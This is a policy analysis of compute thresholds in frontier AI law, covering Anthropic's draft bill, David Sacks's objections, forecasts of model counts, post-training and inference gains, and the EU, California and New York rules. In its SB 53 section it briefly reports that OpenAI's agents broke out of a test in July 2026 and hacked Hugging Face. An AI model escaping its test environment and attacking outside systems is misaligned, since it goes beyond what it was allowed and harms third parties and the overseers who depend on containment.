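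In October 2026 *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on X the next day. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

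Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that 10^25 FLOP was about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. In his view, the rules would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers, while the richest laboratories could easily afford them and might gain an advantage over their rivals.

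Anthropic's best answer is the financial test, which it proposed months before Sacks objected. Under the framework, a startup could train a model far above 10^25 FLOP without new duties if its revenue and research spending stayed below the limits. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had already argued for exempting small developers, and its example of a revenue limit was about $100 million, a fifth of the present figure. When Cimino replied to critics of the draft in October, he defended its approach to state laws, blocking models and the level of harm that counts as catastrophic. The complaints he was answering were mostly that the bill was too weak. Hashim (2026) makes that case at length in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

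If the bill keeps the financial test, Sacks is wrong about most startups, at least for now. But his word "eventually" deserves more attention, because a 10^25 run already costs only about $8 million at Scharre's rates, which is little for a company with $500 million in revenue. As the cost falls further, the compute threshold will exclude fewer of the companies that want to train their own models, and the financial test will decide who is covered. The financial threshold would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI market. A software company could pass it by selling many AI products, even if its models were well behind the frontier.

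The annual review is meant to deal with changes like this, but it can only do so if the law lets the agency act on its findings. Hashim criticizes the draft bill as too rigid in other respects, because it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

Sacks compares 10^25 FLOP with leading models at about 10^27, but the largest run on Epoch AI's list used about half the latter figure, and most of Anthropic's frontier models used a tenth of it or less. A threshold at 10^27 would therefore exclude most of Anthropic's frontier models, though Sacks presumably regards Anthropic as a frontier company. A financial test would come closer to limiting the law to such companies, but EconoTimes does not report him commenting on the one in Anthropic's framework.

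The two sides also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and that these choices matter enormously when many companies can build powerful systems. This is a reason to cover more than the few largest developers. Sacks thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Scharre's reasoning favors a higher threshold if Sacks is right, and a lower one if models trained with 10^25 FLOP can already help someone build a weapon. In that case, the expense to smaller companies would be a reason to make the rules cheaper to follow rather than to exempt their models.

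## Who a fixed threshold covers, and whether it covers the right models

Scharre expected a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to affect relatively few developers through the 2020s. Thirteen months after he published, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 81 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Their forecast doesn't refute Scharre's, because it counts models rather than developers.

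### How many models, and how many developers

Iyngkarran Kumar of the University of Edinburgh and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database runs some months behind releases. They projected how much computing power the whole industry would use and divided it among models of different sizes, rather than extending past counts.

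Kumar and Manning forecast that the total will grow about 4.1-fold a year, an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assume that 40 percent of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. The largest run of each year usually takes between 5 and 50 percent of the training compute. That run and all the models within a factor of ten of it together take about 90 percent. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

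| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows the effect of a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. For example, a regulator might apply its rules for three months at a time to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. The number of models covered barely changes from year to year. But this column counts only each year's new models, while the other two are running totals. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, so either fixed threshold would cover two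 or three times as many new models that year as the relative one, rather than the five or ten times that the running totals suggest.

The steady count also comes largely from the method. The number of models near the frontier depends on the share of training compute used by the largest run, and Kumar and Manning draw that share from the same range every year. At the middle of the range, about 16 percent, their other assumptions give roughly 15 models no matter how fast total compute grows. The actual count was less stable, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

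Early counts of models above 10^25 FLOP were close to the forecast for fixed thresholds. The median forecast for the end of 2024 was 23 models, and Epoch AI had found 24. By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30, a pace that would lead to roughly 45 by the end of the year, the same as the median forecast for that date. Epoch AI also counted two models above 10^26 FLOP.

None of this contradicts Scharre, because one developer can release many models. If ten companies each released two models above 10^26 FLOP every year from 2025 to 2028, the total would be 80, almost exactly the forecast. Ten is plausible, since *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies building frontier systems at five to ten. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to compete at the largest scale, citing newcomers such as xAI and Mistral,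 but they treat this as an assumption and don't forecast the number of companies.

Their totals don't translate directly into legal duties either. Some of the models will be available only in China, and the EU's Act may not apply to image and video generators. The Act could also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which the forecast leaves out. The number of models still matters to the regulator, who may have to review an evaluation for each one. Kumar and Manning mainly worry that governments will have too few staff for this work, which could happen even if only ten companies are involved.

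### Frontier models below the threshold

The forecast assumes that developers will put much of their growing computing power into larger training runs. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models released that year, some of them at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A fixed threshold may therefore miss some of the most capable models even as the number of models above it grows.

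McCandlish's figure is far below the others. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes, which doesn't name a model or a method. Scharre's straight projection for 2026 is 2.4 × 10^27. But McCandlish was describing the actual compute of most of one company's recent models, while Scharre was projecting the largest single run of the year. Epoch AI's outside estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, is 5 × 10^26, which falls between McCandlish's figure and the other two. All four could be roughly right if the models that use the most compute are no longer always the most capable.

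McCandlish's statement is the best evidence of the four, since he works at the company that trained the models. It also helps Anthropic's campaign for a threshold of 10^25, so the figures for each model would be useful.

At Scharre's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 costs less than 1 percent of the almost $10 billion that Anthropic paid for computing and infrastructure in one quarter. This suggests that most of the money went to experiments and serving customers, unless a few undisclosed runs were enormous. If other developers spend in the same way, Kumar and Manning's figure of 40 percent for the share of computing power used to train released models is too high, and fewer models will exceed 10^26 FLOP than they forecast.

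A relative threshold would not solve this problem. A threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's compute would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP and might cover many of Anthropic's models. But if another developer trained a model with the 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP that Scharre projected, the threshold would rise to 2.4 × 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside it even though their capabilities had not changed.

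### Gains that the count misses

The scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pre-training, but developers now get much of their progress from later stages. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that post-training improvements can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 percent of total training compute.

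Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and post-training makes up a fifth of the final total, which is then about 6 × 10^25. If post-training improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, the model performs like one pre-trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and given no post-training. The developer stays below a 10^26 threshold with a model that performs like one well above it. If every developer got the same benefit, compute would still rank their models correctly by capability, and a regulator could lower the threshold. The ranking fails when some developers are much better at post-training than others.

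Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when given more time. Its training compute is the same whether it runs for a second or an hour. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a talk in which OpenAI's Noam Brown compared the approach to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. This is a researcher's claim about his own company's method, but even a hundredth of that gain would exceed the 100-fold gap between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI's small o3-mini later matched o1 in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that the company's mini models used 10^26 FLOP. A developer can also run dozens of small models in parallel on one task, and none of them would need to be near the threshold.

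Scharre concedes that compute is only an input. Heim and Koessler go further and call it a crude proxy for capabilities and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm. They defend it only as a first filter. Under their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government and test the model, and the results determine which safeguards the model needs. They say a regulator may require some precautions based on compute alone, but should drop them if they prove unnecessary.

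Their case rests on developers knowing how much compute a model will use before training starts, the advantage that first drew regulators to the measure. Capability tests and user numbers, another measure they consider, come too late for a first filter.

Using compute only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because later testing can clear those models. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which might never reach testing. When Heim and Koessler wrote, they could reasonably expect the most capable models to be among the largest. McCandlish's disclosure makes that harder to assume, at least for a threshold of 10^26. The problem is smaller at 10^25, because that threshold would miss fewer capable models, but it would also require developers to test more harmless ones.

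Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because post-training used little compute and developers repeat it often. The first reason is weaker now that post-training uses more compute. California's law and the EU's both count post-training, which makes their totals more complete, but they leave out the compute used to run a model after it is trained.

### How the laws can change

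Laws most often define frontier models by compute, according to the think tank Third Way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have all provided one, but the bodies they made responsible for updating the thresholds have very different powers.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent, so the rules can cover powerful models trained with little compute. Kumar and Manning note that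 the EU can also raise or lower the threshold.

California's SB 53 has less room for adjustment. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" has trained or started to train such a model, and a "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to write the safety frameworks the law requires. A company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue and however capable its models.

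The department must review these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance whether the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favor compute over capability tests. But the department must also make sure that "frontier model" covers models at the frontier of AI development. If some frontier models use less than 10^26 FLOP, the department will have to choose between a lower threshold and a definition that is harder to apply.

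It can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The threshold will therefore stay at 10^26 until the legislature passes another law.

McCandlish cited a California review of the threshold, probably the wider report that the state's Government Operations Agency published on November 18, 2026. The report's proposals include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the baseline standards applied to every company, a compute threshold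 would no longer determine who had to meet them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

SB 53 has also missed an event for reasons unrelated to compute. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That threshold concerns the kind of incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not have made this one reportable.

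New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, but its definitions are easier to change. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be responsible for updating them as technology and standards develop. New York can therefore respond faster than California, though developers with models near the threshold will be less certain about next year's rules. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and differences between the states could become a problem if each revises its definitions separately.

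Tests based on money change over time too. A late amendment to California's failed SB 1047 covered a model only if its training compute had also cost at least $100 million. At Scharre's prices, the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run fell below $100 million around mid-2025, and by 2028 a developer would need about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to spend that much. The cost test would therefore have raised the compute threshold every year without a vote. Under SB 53's revenue test, a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the largest model in the world and still avoid the duties that apply only to large frontier developers.

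### Regulating companies instead of models

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage mainly on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI, even one with no revenue. They aren't committed to the $1 billion figure, and they also consider combining a spending test with a compute threshold.

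They also argue that training compute is becoming harder to define. A training run may fail and restart from a saved copy, and a law would have to specify whether to count the repeated work. If models keep learning after release, the total might have to include some of the compute used to run them. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to design their training around the answers. A company's spending is more familiar to legislators than its training methods, and it changes more slowly.

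The other part concerns risks that aren't tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build powerful models of its own, or an employee might sabotage a company's security systems. Rules based on a model's properties would not address either risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A drug, by contrast, doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. Under company-wide rules, a developer could regularly report any major new capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

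Companies might try to escape a spending test by splitting their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this, since banking and labor law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious.

They take more seriously the objection that such a law would cover too little. If dangerous capabilities spread, a small company well behind the frontier could train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. At Scharre's rates, matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would cost less than $1 million by 2028, far below the $1 billion in the sample wording. A compute threshold of 10^26 would miss that model too. Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but lowering a spending test far enough to cover the model would bring in thousands of companies that do nothing dangerous.

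Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new dangers are likely to appear first in their systems. They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They doubt that strict controls on possessing and using powerful models would work without close international cooperation, and they worry that such controls would harm personal liberty. They most clearly support heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges the same gap. It warns that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and leaves that problem to future legislation.
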